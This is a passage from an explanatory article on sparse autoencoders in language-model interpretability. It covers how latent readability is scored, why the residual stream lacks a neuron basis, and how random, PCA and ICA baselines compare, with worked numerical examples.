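# Benchmarking Residual Stream Dictionary Features Without a Neuron Basis

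## Sparse autoencoders and how their latents are scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It re-expresses each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few units chosen from thousands or even millions. Researchers hope each unit will match something a person can name, such as Arabic text or a closing bracket. SAEs are a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Nobody has an independent list of what a language model represents, so researchers judge an SAE largely by how readable its units are, and a readability score means little without a baseline. The first detailed study used the model's own neurons as the baseline. Much of the later work applies SAEs to a part of the model that has no neurons, so researchers have had to look for other baselines.

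### Neurons, the residual stream and superposition

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so the vector for "bank" can include information from "river" earlier in the sentence. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers just after the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons. ReLU, a common choice for this function, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

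Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. The running vector at a token position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and the model predicts the next token from its final value. The residual stream has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M, a small open model, and 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B.

Individual neurons in such a network are mostly hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They arise partly because training can favor a neuron that responds to several kinds of context. Bricken and colleagues imagine one neuron, either on or off, and four equally likely contexts, each followed by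 a different token. If the neuron fires for only the first context, the model predicts the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for the first two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.69.

The other suspected cause is superposition. A feature here is a property that the model itself represents, and superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by giving them directions that are not orthogonal. A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, reading off one feature picks up a little of the others. If most features are absent from most tokens, as seems likely for things like Arabic script or DNA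 sequences, this interference stays small and the model gains more from the extra features than it loses. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that if each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, a method that searches for such sums might recover the list. Superposition is well supported in toy networks, but it is still a hypothesis that language models use it at scale.

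### What an SAE computes

An SAE has one hidden layer. Its input x is an activation vector with d numbers, for instance the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Its hidden units are its latents, and there are n of them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form, here with simpler letters:

z = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

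x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset c from the input and multiplies the result by the matrix W, which has one row per latent. Entry i of the product measures how far the shifted input points along row i. The bias bᵢ raises or lowers this value, and ReLU sets it to zero if it is negative. The result, zᵢ, is latent i's activation on this token, and it is zero for nearly all latents. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has its own column of D, called its decoder direction. The SAE scales each direction by its latent's activation, adds them up and adds back the offset to get the reconstruction x̂. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. Because the encoder determines when a latent fires and the decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction, the two can be mismatched.

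Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimize

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₙ|)

over billions of activation vectors in the larger runs. The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes activations towards zero, and λ sets how hard. Cunningham and colleagues also hold every dictionary direction at a fixed length. Otherwise training could halve all the activations and double all the directions, which would cut the penalty while leaving the reconstruction exactly as it was.

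The L1 penalty shrinks activations that should be large as well as those that should be zero. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a TopK SAE, which computes W(x − c), keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. This makes a sparsity penalty unnecessary, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. It also means k sets the number of active latents directly, whereas λ has to be tuned to get approximately the desired number. The JumpReLU SAE instead learns a threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero.

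The expansion factor is the number of latents, n, divided by the input dimension, d. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with expansion factors from 1× (512 latents) to 256× (131,072 latents). L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and it is usually much smaller than n. For example, one widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 125, so fewer than 1% of its latents are active on an average token.

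Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared error of always predicting the average activation. An SAE that does no better than predicting the average scores 0.

Loss recovered looks at the language model's predictions. One runs the model three times, with its activations intact, with the SAE's reconstruction in their place, and with zeros in their place, and records the prediction loss each time. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used suite of SAE tests, define the score in a way that comes to

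(loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss with zeros − loss intact)

so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than deleting the activations. In the residual stream this flatters the SAE. Everything the model has computed so far passes through that vector, so zeroing it is catastrophic and almost any reconstruction looks good beside it. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream and got 98.2% on this measure. Yet GPT-4 running on the reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget.

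Sparsity and reconstruction do not determine whether a person could describe a latent in words. An SAE of unlimited width could achieve an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction without explaining anything, by having one latent for every possible activation vector.

### Scoring a description

A million latents are too many to interpret by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called simulation scoring for the neurons of GPT-2, and SAE researchers adopted it. One model, the explainer, receives passages on which the neuron or latent fires, with the activations marked, and writes a short description. A second model, the simulator, receives the description and new passages, and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and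 actual activations.

In their version of simulation scoring, Cunningham and colleagues cut 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text and rescaled each latent's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote a description from five of the twenty fragments with the strongest activations. GPT-3.5 then predicted activations on five other strong fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. The first latent in one of their dictionaries was described as "parts of individual names, especially last names" and scored 0.33, while a latent for words beginning with W scored 0.55. A perfect description would score 1, and an unrelated one should score about 0. The test includes strong fragments because latents fire so rarely that a handful of random fragments may contain no activation worth predicting. Including them also raises scores, which fell considerably when Cunningham and colleagues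 used random fragments alone. Simulation scores from different mixes are therefore not directly comparable.

Simulation is also slow and expensive, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced it with a yes-or-no question. In detection, a language model acting as judge reads a description and a set of passages and says which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passages are marked, and the judge says whether they are the ones that activate the latent. According to Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, the incorrect examples are passages where the latent does not activate, with random tokens marked in the same proportion as in the real ones. A description that says only which common word a latent fires on can do well at fuzzing, because it names the right tokens, but noticeably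 worse at detection, which requires picking out the right contexts. Paulo and colleagues estimate that fuzzing 100,000 latents costs about $680 with Llama 70B, against $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings of 81 descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

The score on these tests is either accuracy or AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen activating passage higher than a randomly chosen silent one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

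Bills and colleagues found a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Suppose a latent does the same, and the explainer describes it as "the word 'stop'". The ten snippets below, with made-up activations, show how the scores behave. Each is scored only at the word in italics.

| Snippet | Actual activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| you can't *stop* the rain | 10 | 10 |
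| please don't *stop* now | 9 | 10 |
| they won't *stop* calling | 8 | 10 |
| I couldn't *stop* laughing | 7 | 10 |
| he didn't *stop* there | 6 | 10 |
| waiting at the bus *stop* | 0 | 10 |
| *stop* the car | 0 | 10 |
| a cup of green *tea* | 0 | 0 |
| the *committee* met on Friday | 0 | 0 |
| add two *eggs* | 0 | 0 |

For the simulation score, the actual activations average 4 and the predictions average 7. The products of each snippet's two deviations from these averages sum to 120. The squared deviations sum to 170 for the actual activations and 210 for the predictions. The correlation is 120 ÷ √(170 × 210), or about 0.64.

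The judge predicts "yes" for seven snippets and "no" for three. Eight of the ten predictions are correct, so the classification score, which is the judge's accuracy, is 0.8. AUROC compares each of the five firing snippets with each of the five silent ones. The firing snippet has the higher prediction in 15 of the 25 pairs, and the other 10 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (15 + 5) ÷ 25, which is also 0.8.

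Replacing the bus stop and the car with two more snippets of ordinary text without the word "stop" leaves the description just as wrong, but raises the correlation to 0.97 and both classification scores to a perfect 1. Random text seldom contains the near miss that would expose an over-broad description. This is why EleutherAI, the research group behind detection and fuzzing, calls simulation scoring biased toward recall, meaning that a description scores well if it covers all the firing cases and loses little for covering too much. Gao and colleagues make the same criticism using the original "stop" unit, and add that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

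The accuracy a judge can get without any information also depends on the mix of passages in the test. Paulo and colleagues use 100 activating and 100 silent passages, so that baseline is 0.5. SAEBench gives its judge 14 passages, four that activate the latent and ten chosen at random. A judge that always answered "no" would score about 0.71, as long as the random passages are silent. An accuracy of 0.75 is therefore well above the baseline on the first test but barely above it on the second.

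### What the scores leave out

Every number in the table depends only on the encoder. If the "stop" latent were given another latent's decoder direction, it would write something quite different into the residual stream, but its scores would stay the same. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of the 16,384-latent SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The auto-interpretability score stayed at 0.790. The score fell from 0.697 to 0.290 on RAVEL, a test that uses latents to change one fact about a city or a person while leaving the others unchanged.

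In OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills and colleagues warn that their explanations describe how a neuron responds to input text, not its downstream effects. They also defined a stricter test that puts the simulated activations into the running model and measures how far its output shifts. But this test takes so much compute that they mostly use correlation instead, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations directly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal power over the model's behaviour. Paulo and colleagues built a score for the effects of intervening on a latent, and found that it correlates slightly negatively with fuzzing scores.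 Some latents that look like noise from the input side have a clear effect on the output. A high auto-interpretability score should therefore be treated only as evidence that someone has described when a latent fires.

### Baselines and null models

Interpreting a score requires a baseline, which is an alternative set of directions or latents that researchers score in the same way as the SAE they are studying. Chanin's audit used an SAE with random weights and a single firing threshold, tuned so that its L0 matched the trained SAE's. The random SAE scored 0.694 and the trained SAE scored 0.790. The trained SAE's gain is therefore 0.29 over a score of 0.5 but only about 0.10 over the random SAE, so two thirds of the apparent success needed no SAE training. Most of that two thirds probably comes from SAEBench's lopsided mix of passages, since a judge who answered "no" for every passage would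 score roughly 0.694. The remaining gap is still real, since Chanin reran the full-size test on a larger SAE with different random seeds and estimated that a difference between two single runs is meaningful only if it is at least about 0.016.

A null model is a stricter baseline, from which the researcher has deliberately removed the thing under test. Chanin's random SAE is a null model for SAE training, because it keeps the text and the language model the same and removes only what the SAE learned. To test whether latents reflect what the language model learned, one has to remove that learning from the language model and train an ordinary SAE on the result. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) argues that any trustworthy measure should pass this check, because it should separate features the model acquired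 in training from by-products of the text or the architecture. Bricken and colleagues had raised a similar concern, that activations reflect both the data and what the model does to the data, so a method that uses only activations can pick up either.

A latent may be readable because of the SAE method, the text, the transformer's architecture or what the model learned, and usually a combination of these. How much of a high score a baseline reproduces depends on which of these factors it keeps.

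## Why the residual stream has no neurons to compare with

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. The neurons were a natural baseline for the SAE latents because the same tests could be run on both. The main SAE had 4,096 latents. They excluded 168 that never fired on 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million, then compared the rest with the neurons.

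Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored latents and neurons blind. Jermyn looked at examples from each unit's whole range of activation, because many neurons look consistent at their strongest activations but respond to a mixture of things at weaker ones. The rubric awarded up to 14 points for confidence in an interpretation, how well it fitted the activating tokens and the next tokens that the unit promotes, and how specific it was. Jermyn scored 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent interval scored 12, and the authors considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

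The result held when Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote the descriptions and predicted the activations. Bricken and colleagues also tested how units affect the model's output. A unit makes some next tokens more likely when it fires, and Claude had to distinguish these from an equal number of random tokens using only the unit's description. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

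Neurons were a fair baseline for latents because the comparison changed almost nothing except the choice of units. Both describe the same 512 numbers on the same text, and the same judge scored them. They also have the same form, since a neuron's input and output weights correspond to a latent's encoder and decoder directions, with a ReLU in between. The model computes with exactly these 512 neurons, so nobody had to choose them, and anyone looking for meaningful parts would start there.

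The match was imperfect because latents fire more rarely than neurons, and a unit that fires rarely may be easier to describe. On random text, 88% of a latent's activations were zero on average, compared with 54% of a neuron's. Paulo and colleagues later tested how much this matters by keeping only the most active neurons on each token. The neurons' scores rose but stayed well below those of SAE latents, so sparsity explains only part of the gap.

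Bricken and colleagues also checked that the SAE had not just rediscovered unusually clean neurons. One latent fires on Arabic script, and 27 neurons have a weight of at least 0.1 in its decoder direction. The neuron whose activity most closely tracks this latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, repeated the work on another one-layer model and found that 92% of decoder directions were spread over many neurons, while a single neuron accounted well for only 4%.

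### Rotating the residual stream

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture treats differently from other axes. We can test for one by multiplying the activation vector by an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates it (and may reflect it) while preserving lengths and angles. We then try to undo this change by adjusting the weight matrices on either side. If the network still computes the same function, the architecture does not distinguish the old axes from the new ones.

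The residual stream passes this test, at least until normalization comes in. Every part of a transformer that reads the stream starts by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and every part that writes to the stream ends with one. An MLP, for example, computes W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is the nonlinear function. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the substitution:

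x → Qx,  W_in → W_in Qᵀ,  W_out → Q W_out

Because QᵀQ is the identity matrix, the new W_in applied to the new x gives W_in QᵀQx = W_in x, so the neurons receive the same inputs and produce the same activations. The new W_out then adds the old update, rotated by Q, to the rotated stream, so the result is the old sum rotated by Q. The same holds for attention, which also reads from and writes to the stream through matrices. Rotating the token embeddings and absorbing the inverse rotation into the matrix that produces the predictions then leaves the model's output unchanged.

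A two-dimensional example shows this. The residual stream has two coordinates, the MLP has one neuron, and Q is a rotation of about 53 degrees with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The neuron reads the stream, fires, and writes its update, and then the model computes a score for one possible next token.

| | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Residual vector | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Neuron's reading weights | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
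| Neuron's input | 2 + 2 = 4 | −0.4 + 4.4 = 4 |
| Activation after ReLU | 4 | 4 |
| Neuron's writing weights | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Updated residual vector | (5, 2) | (1.4, 5.2) |
| Reading weights for the token | (1, −1) | (1.4, 0.2) |
| Token's score | 5 − 2 = 3 | 1.96 + 1.04 = 3 |

The two models give the same output on every input, but on this input the first residual coordinate starts at 1 in one model and at −1 in the other. If a researcher treats that axis as a unit that fires when it is positive, the unit fires in the first model but not in the second. An auto-interpretability score for a residual axis would therefore depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights the researcher happened to have.

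The same step fails for neurons. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 1 and 2. ReLU leaves both unchanged, so the activations are (1, 2). Rotating the inputs first gives (−1, 2), ReLU turns this into (0, 2), and rotating back gives (1.6, 1.2). No later matrix can repair this for all inputs, because ReLU has erased the first coordinate. One can reorder the neurons, or multiply a ReLU neuron's input by a positive number and divide its output by the same number, but that only relabels or rescales the same units. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves the invariance for a whole transformer block by allowing any rotation of the residual stream but only reordering the neurons.

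So Pythia-70M's residual stream does have 512 coordinates, but mainly because a computer has to store the vector as some list of numbers.

### Normalization

The argument so far leaves out normalization. Transformers normalize the residual vector before each part reads it, and the most common older method, layer normalization (LayerNorm), depends on the axes. It subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. Even before the learned part, the result depends on whether we rotate the vector before or after normalizing it. LayerNorm turns (1, 2) into (−1, 1), which the rotation Q would carry to (−1.4, −0.2). Applying Q first gives (−1, 2), which LayerNorm turns into (−1, 1).

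RMSNorm, a simpler alternative to LayerNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. This divisor depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. *KroQuant* (2026) compared rotating before and after normalization on 32 random vectors of 64 dimensions. The two results differed by as much as 0.92 in a coordinate with LayerNorm, but by less than two millionths with RMSNorm, which is rounding error. RMSNorm still rules out stretching the stream, since that would change lengths, but it allows rotation.

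LayerNorm also depends on the axes only in a limited way. Subtracting the average removes the vector's component along one direction, the one with equal entries in every coordinate. LayerNorm commutes with any rotation that leaves this direction in place, once the learned rescaling and shifting have been moved into the next component's weights and biases. This direction lies at an equal angle to all the axes, so it gives no reason to expect any of them to be meaningful. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* explains that a LayerNorm transformer also has an exact equivalent that uses RMSNorm, with the subtraction folded into neighbouring matrices.

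### What training does to the axes

Trained models still have some residual axes that stand out. *BERT Busters* (2021) identified a few outlier dimensions in the layer outputs of six models related to BERT, an early transformer for analysing text, and in four other transformers, including GPT-2. Disabling these dimensions, which changed less than 0.0001% of a model's parameters, could significantly disrupt its performance, though the effect varied between models. Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, found that some coordinates of large language models take values up to 20 times larger than any other.

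This is surprising in an architecture with no privileged basis. If a model represents something along an arbitrary direction, that direction should spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its length in each, or about 3% in a stream of 1,280 dimensions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates why the large values line up with single axes.

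They studied a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions, and counted a dimension as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such dimensions. To avoid an arbitrary threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian. If every feature lies along a random direction, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a Gaussian, so their kurtosis, computed for each vector and averaged over many tokens, should be close to 3.

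The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3 in the trained model, but almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation of the same activations. Some of the model's axes were therefore special in a way that random axes were not.

Kurtosis is very sensitive to a few extreme values. If 1,279 coordinates of a vector are ordinary Gaussian draws and one is 20 times their standard deviation, the vector's kurtosis is about 74. A high kurtosis can therefore come from a handful of axes and is little evidence about the rest.

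Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. When they replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has no preferred axes, the tails stayed as heavy or became heavier. They also tested whether rounding was to blame, since computers lose precision when they add large and small numbers in the same coordinate. When they rotated the finished model, including its weights, its loss rose by far less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

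The most informative experiment applied the rotations during training. One model had a single random rotation between the residual stream and all the layers, so the layers computed in one set of axes and passed information along in another. Its residual coordinates had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but the coordinates in which its layers computed had tails about as heavy as the ordinary model's. A second model had a different rotation at every point where a layer read or wrote, and its heavy tails nearly vanished. Both models predicted text as well as the ordinary one, so the transformer evidently did not need special axes. Something in training still produced them when all the layers shared a basis.

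The main suspected cause was the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Stochastic gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so its steps don't depend on the choice of axes. Adam, the dominant optimizer for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. On the first step, this leaves little more than the sign of each gradient, so a gradient of (1, 2) leads to a step proportional to (1, 1). Rotating the gradient with Q gives (−1, 2), which leads to a step proportional to (−1, 1). Rotating that step back gives (0.2, 1.4), which points in a different direction from (1, 1). The path that training takes with Adam therefore depends on the axes in which the computer stores the weights.

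Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the cause by elimination and did not claim to have proved it. Later work has strengthened the case a good deal. *S2D* (2026) summarizes a comparison of small models, with about 12 million parameters, in which excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) quickly rose above 100 under Adam but stayed much lower under stochastic gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) effectively eliminated the outliers by having Adam compute its running estimates in a rotated basis.

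Removing the outliers from a BERT model does so much damage because the model learned during training to depend on what they carry. Outliers are still unnecessary, since another model can reach the same performance without putting anything comparable on single axes. Rotation can also remove them from a finished model without losing what they carry. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with four-bit numbers, rotates the activations and absorbs the rotation into the weights, which leaves the output unchanged apart from the rounding. The large component is still in the rotated stream, but it is spread across many coordinates.

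How special the axes are may also differ between newer models. Some developers have moved to Muon, an optimizer that adjusts its steps along directions computed from the gradient matrix as a whole. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that the developers of Kimi K2, a very large open model, used a version of it. But *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the embeddings and the output matrix, which both connect directly to the residual stream, often still get Adam-style updates. Whether such a model has outlier axes has to be measured.

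### Special axes are not readable axes

An axis can be unusual without being interpretable, and a baseline for readability needs interpretable axes. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 residual axes of Pythia-70M in the same way as 150 of their SAE latents. They counted negative values on an axis as zero, since a latent cannot be negative. The axes were no more interpretable than random directions, as expected from the rotation argument.

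One of their latents fires only on apostrophes, or occasionally on similar punctuation at low strength. They looked for the residual axis that best represented an apostrophe and found one whose strongest activations include many apostrophes, but its middle and lower activations are mostly on other things. Of the four axes with the most extreme values on the apostrophe in their test sentence (the two highest and the two lowest), three were outlier dimensions, whose size on that token seems to have had little to do with apostrophes. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) ties outlier dimensions to how often tokens occur, which a short description of a topic or a word would not capture.

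Axes and random directions tie on average, but a few axes could be exceptions. If outliers were as common in Pythia-70M as in the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, 150 axes would include two to seven of them. Even if all of those were perfectly readable, they would not change the average much. The result shows that the ordinary residual axis has no advantage, so using the axes in place of neurons amounts to using random directions.

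Cunningham and colleagues attribute the outliers to Adam saving gradients with limited precision. Experiments by Elhage and colleagues are evidence against this explanation and suggest that the cause is Adam's separate rescaling of each weight. Which explanation is correct does not affect the scores.

### Neurons from other layers

Researchers could still compare residual stream features with neurons from the MLP layers, as Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did in *Scaling Monosemanticity* for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer and so takes less compute. They also hoped to reduce the problem of what they call cross-layer superposition, where a feature is spread over neurons in several layers that all write to the stream.

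This choice raised the worry that an SAE trained there might just be recovering the activity of individual neurons in the earlier layers, in which case a researcher could skip the SAE and inspect the neurons. Templeton and colleagues took a random subset of the latents in their smallest SAE, which had about a million, and correlated each one's activations with those of every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so it accounted for at most 9% of the variance in the latent's activity. They also inspected the best-matching neurons for a random set of latents by hand and saw almost no resemblance in meaning. The latents did not correlate strongly with any of the residual stream's own axes either.

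That showed the latents were different from the neurons, but not that they were easier to interpret. To test that, Templeton and colleagues read random samples of 50 latents and 50 neurons and judged the neurons significantly less interpretable, since they typically fired in several unrelated contexts. They then had Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model, write descriptions of 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predict their activations on new text. The latents scored significantly higher on average. Finally, Opus rated how well the activating text matched the description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), and the latents were significantly more specific than neurons in the previous layer.

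This is good evidence that the SAE was not only copying neurons. Some overlap exists, since 18% of latents have a stronger match, and the test considers only one neuron at a time, so a latent could still combine a handful of them. The borrowed neurons are a weaker baseline for readability than those in the one-layer study, where neurons and latents described the same 512 numbers. Here, a neuron several layers back and a latent in the middle of the stream describe different vectors, and the stream also contains the token embeddings and everything that attention has brought over from other positions. If the latents are more readable, that may be because the residual stream holds more readable information at that point, whatever method is used to break it up.

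Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the residual stream score slightly better than SAEs trained on MLP outputs, but here too we cannot tell whether the SAE or the site explains the difference.

Projecting the residual stream onto a neuron's output weights does not recover the neuron's activation. In the transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, 512 neurons write into a stream of 128 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap, and a projection onto one of them also picks up what many other neurons have written. It also picks up contributions from the embeddings and attention. The output weights would therefore provide another set of directions that somebody had to choose, without the ReLU that made the neurons the model's own units.

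Neurons are also easy to beat. Bricken and colleagues' median neuron scored 0, so almost any method that produces consistent units would score higher, and the higher score would be little evidence of where the consistency came from. Bricken and colleagues added a control with shuffled weights for this reason. A baseline at the same site has to consist of directions in the residual stream. Since the architecture supplies none, researchers have to generate them, most simply at random.

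## Random directions, principal components and independent components

The simplest substitute for a neuron baseline is another set of directions in the same residual stream. Researchers can score random directions, principal components and independent components on the same model and text as the SAE latents, so any difference in scores must come from how each method chooses its directions or turns them into activations.

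### How each method picks its directions

A direction is a vector v of length 1, and its projection on a token is v · x, which measures how far the residual vector x points along v. Drawing d numbers from a Gaussian distribution and dividing the resulting vector by its length gives a random direction, with every direction equally likely. Random directions use no information about the model or the text, so they mainly test the scoring procedure. If they score well, a good score for an SAE latent means little.

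Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. No other k fixed directions reconstruct the activations better than the first k components. Using PCA as a baseline tests the hypothesis that the model's important features have high variance and are perpendicular to each other.

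Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the projections of the data are least Gaussian. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024) describes ICA as centring the data, "whitening" it by rescaling every component to a variance of 1, and then searching for these directions. Whitening removes the differences in variance that PCA relies on. The search works because a sum of many independent quantities tends to look Gaussian. A direction that mixes many features will therefore look Gaussian, while one that isolates a single rare feature will be near zero most of the time and occasionally large.

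Suppose a stream has two dimensions and one feature along each axis. Each feature is independently 1 on 5% of tokens, −1 on another 5%, and 0 on the rest. The variance is 0.1 in every direction, so PCA cannot distinguish the two axes from any other perpendicular pair. But the kurtosis is 10 along an axis and only 6.5 along a diagonal, so ICA finds the axes. With 512 such features in 512 dimensions, a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3.04, which is almost the Gaussian value of 3.

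ICA returns at most d directions, so it cannot recover all the features of a model in superposition. It also assumes that features are statistically independent, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that they may not be. An SAE assumes only that a few latents at a time are enough to reconstruct each activation vector, so it does not need independent features or orthogonal directions. Comparing SAEs with PCA and ICA therefore tests whether optimizing for sparsity finds more interpretable directions than optimizing for variance or non-Gaussianity.

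### The comparison on Pythia-70M

Cunningham and colleagues compared all of these methods on the residual stream at each of Pythia-70M's six layers. Their SAEs had 1,024 latents, twice the number of residual stream dimensions. The team scored 150 units per method by simulation, using their usual mix of strong and random fragments. They set negative projections on random directions to zero, as they did for the residual axes. They fitted PCA on as much data as the SAEs. ICA converged too slowly for that, so they fitted it on about 4 million activation vectors, while the SAEs in the study trained on 5 to 50 million.

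SAE latents scored far above every baseline in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. ICA, the best baseline overall, scored about as well as the SAE by layer 4 (counting from 0), and in the last layer the SAE had almost no advantage.

The decline may occur because SAEs work less well in later layers, or because the test suits those layers less well. A late latent can be easier to describe by what it makes the model write next, which the simulator isn't shown. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found a last-layer latent that raises the probability of every variant of a closing parenthesis. A test that misses this kind of meaning would give good and bad directions more similar scores. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

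SAE dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well per latent as larger ones, though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. So the SAE's advantage in readability does not depend on having more directions than PCA or ICA, and it is only weak evidence for superposition.

### Random directions can look meaningful

Random directions scored poorly on Pythia-70M, but an older experiment shows how easily people can find meaning in them. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took a vector of 768 numbers from BERT's final layer for each of about 625,000 sentences from four collections. Two annotators then looked for a shared pattern in the ten sentences with the largest projections onto a given direction. They also saw sets of ten sentences drawn at random, without knowing which sets these were.

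| What the annotators saw | Number of sets | Both found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a single coordinate | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues call the coordinates in the first row neurons. These coordinates are axes of BERT's output vector, so this is another case in which axes do about as well as random directions.

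The ten sentences did share something, but what they shared changed with the collection. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, while those from a set of Wikipedia passages were about historical events and began with a date. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of the activations. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be close to each other and share a topic. They also attribute it to the narrow range of text in each collection and to differences between annotators, some of whom found patterns far more often than others.

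Simulation scoring partly guards against this because it tests the description on new fragments. But the explainer and simulator both use text from a single collection, so a description that holds only for web text could score well.

Mixing strong and random fragments can mislead in another way. Before the comparison above, the same group had scored an early SAE on layer 2 of Pythia-70M's residual stream. Its latents beat every baseline on strong fragments and on random fragments separately, but did no better than the residual axes on the two together. Some axes stay high throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers. Suppose an axis has values of 8, 9, 10 and 9 on four tokens of a numerical passage, and 0, 1, 2 and 1 on four tokens of a random one. The description "numeric text" leads the simulator to predict 10 throughout the first passage and 0 throughout the second. The correlation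 over all eight tokens is 0.98, although the description explains none of the variation within either passage.

For the larger study, Cunningham and colleagues scored every method again on random fragments only. The SAE latents still scored highest, most clearly in the early layers. Cunningham and colleagues expect this test to understate the SAE's lead, since a sparse latent barely fires on a random fragment and the simulator has little to predict. The procedure also skips any unit whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments. This removes only very rare latents, since an ordinary direction varies in every fragment, and it could raise or lower the SAE's average.

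### A cut at zero and a cut at a threshold

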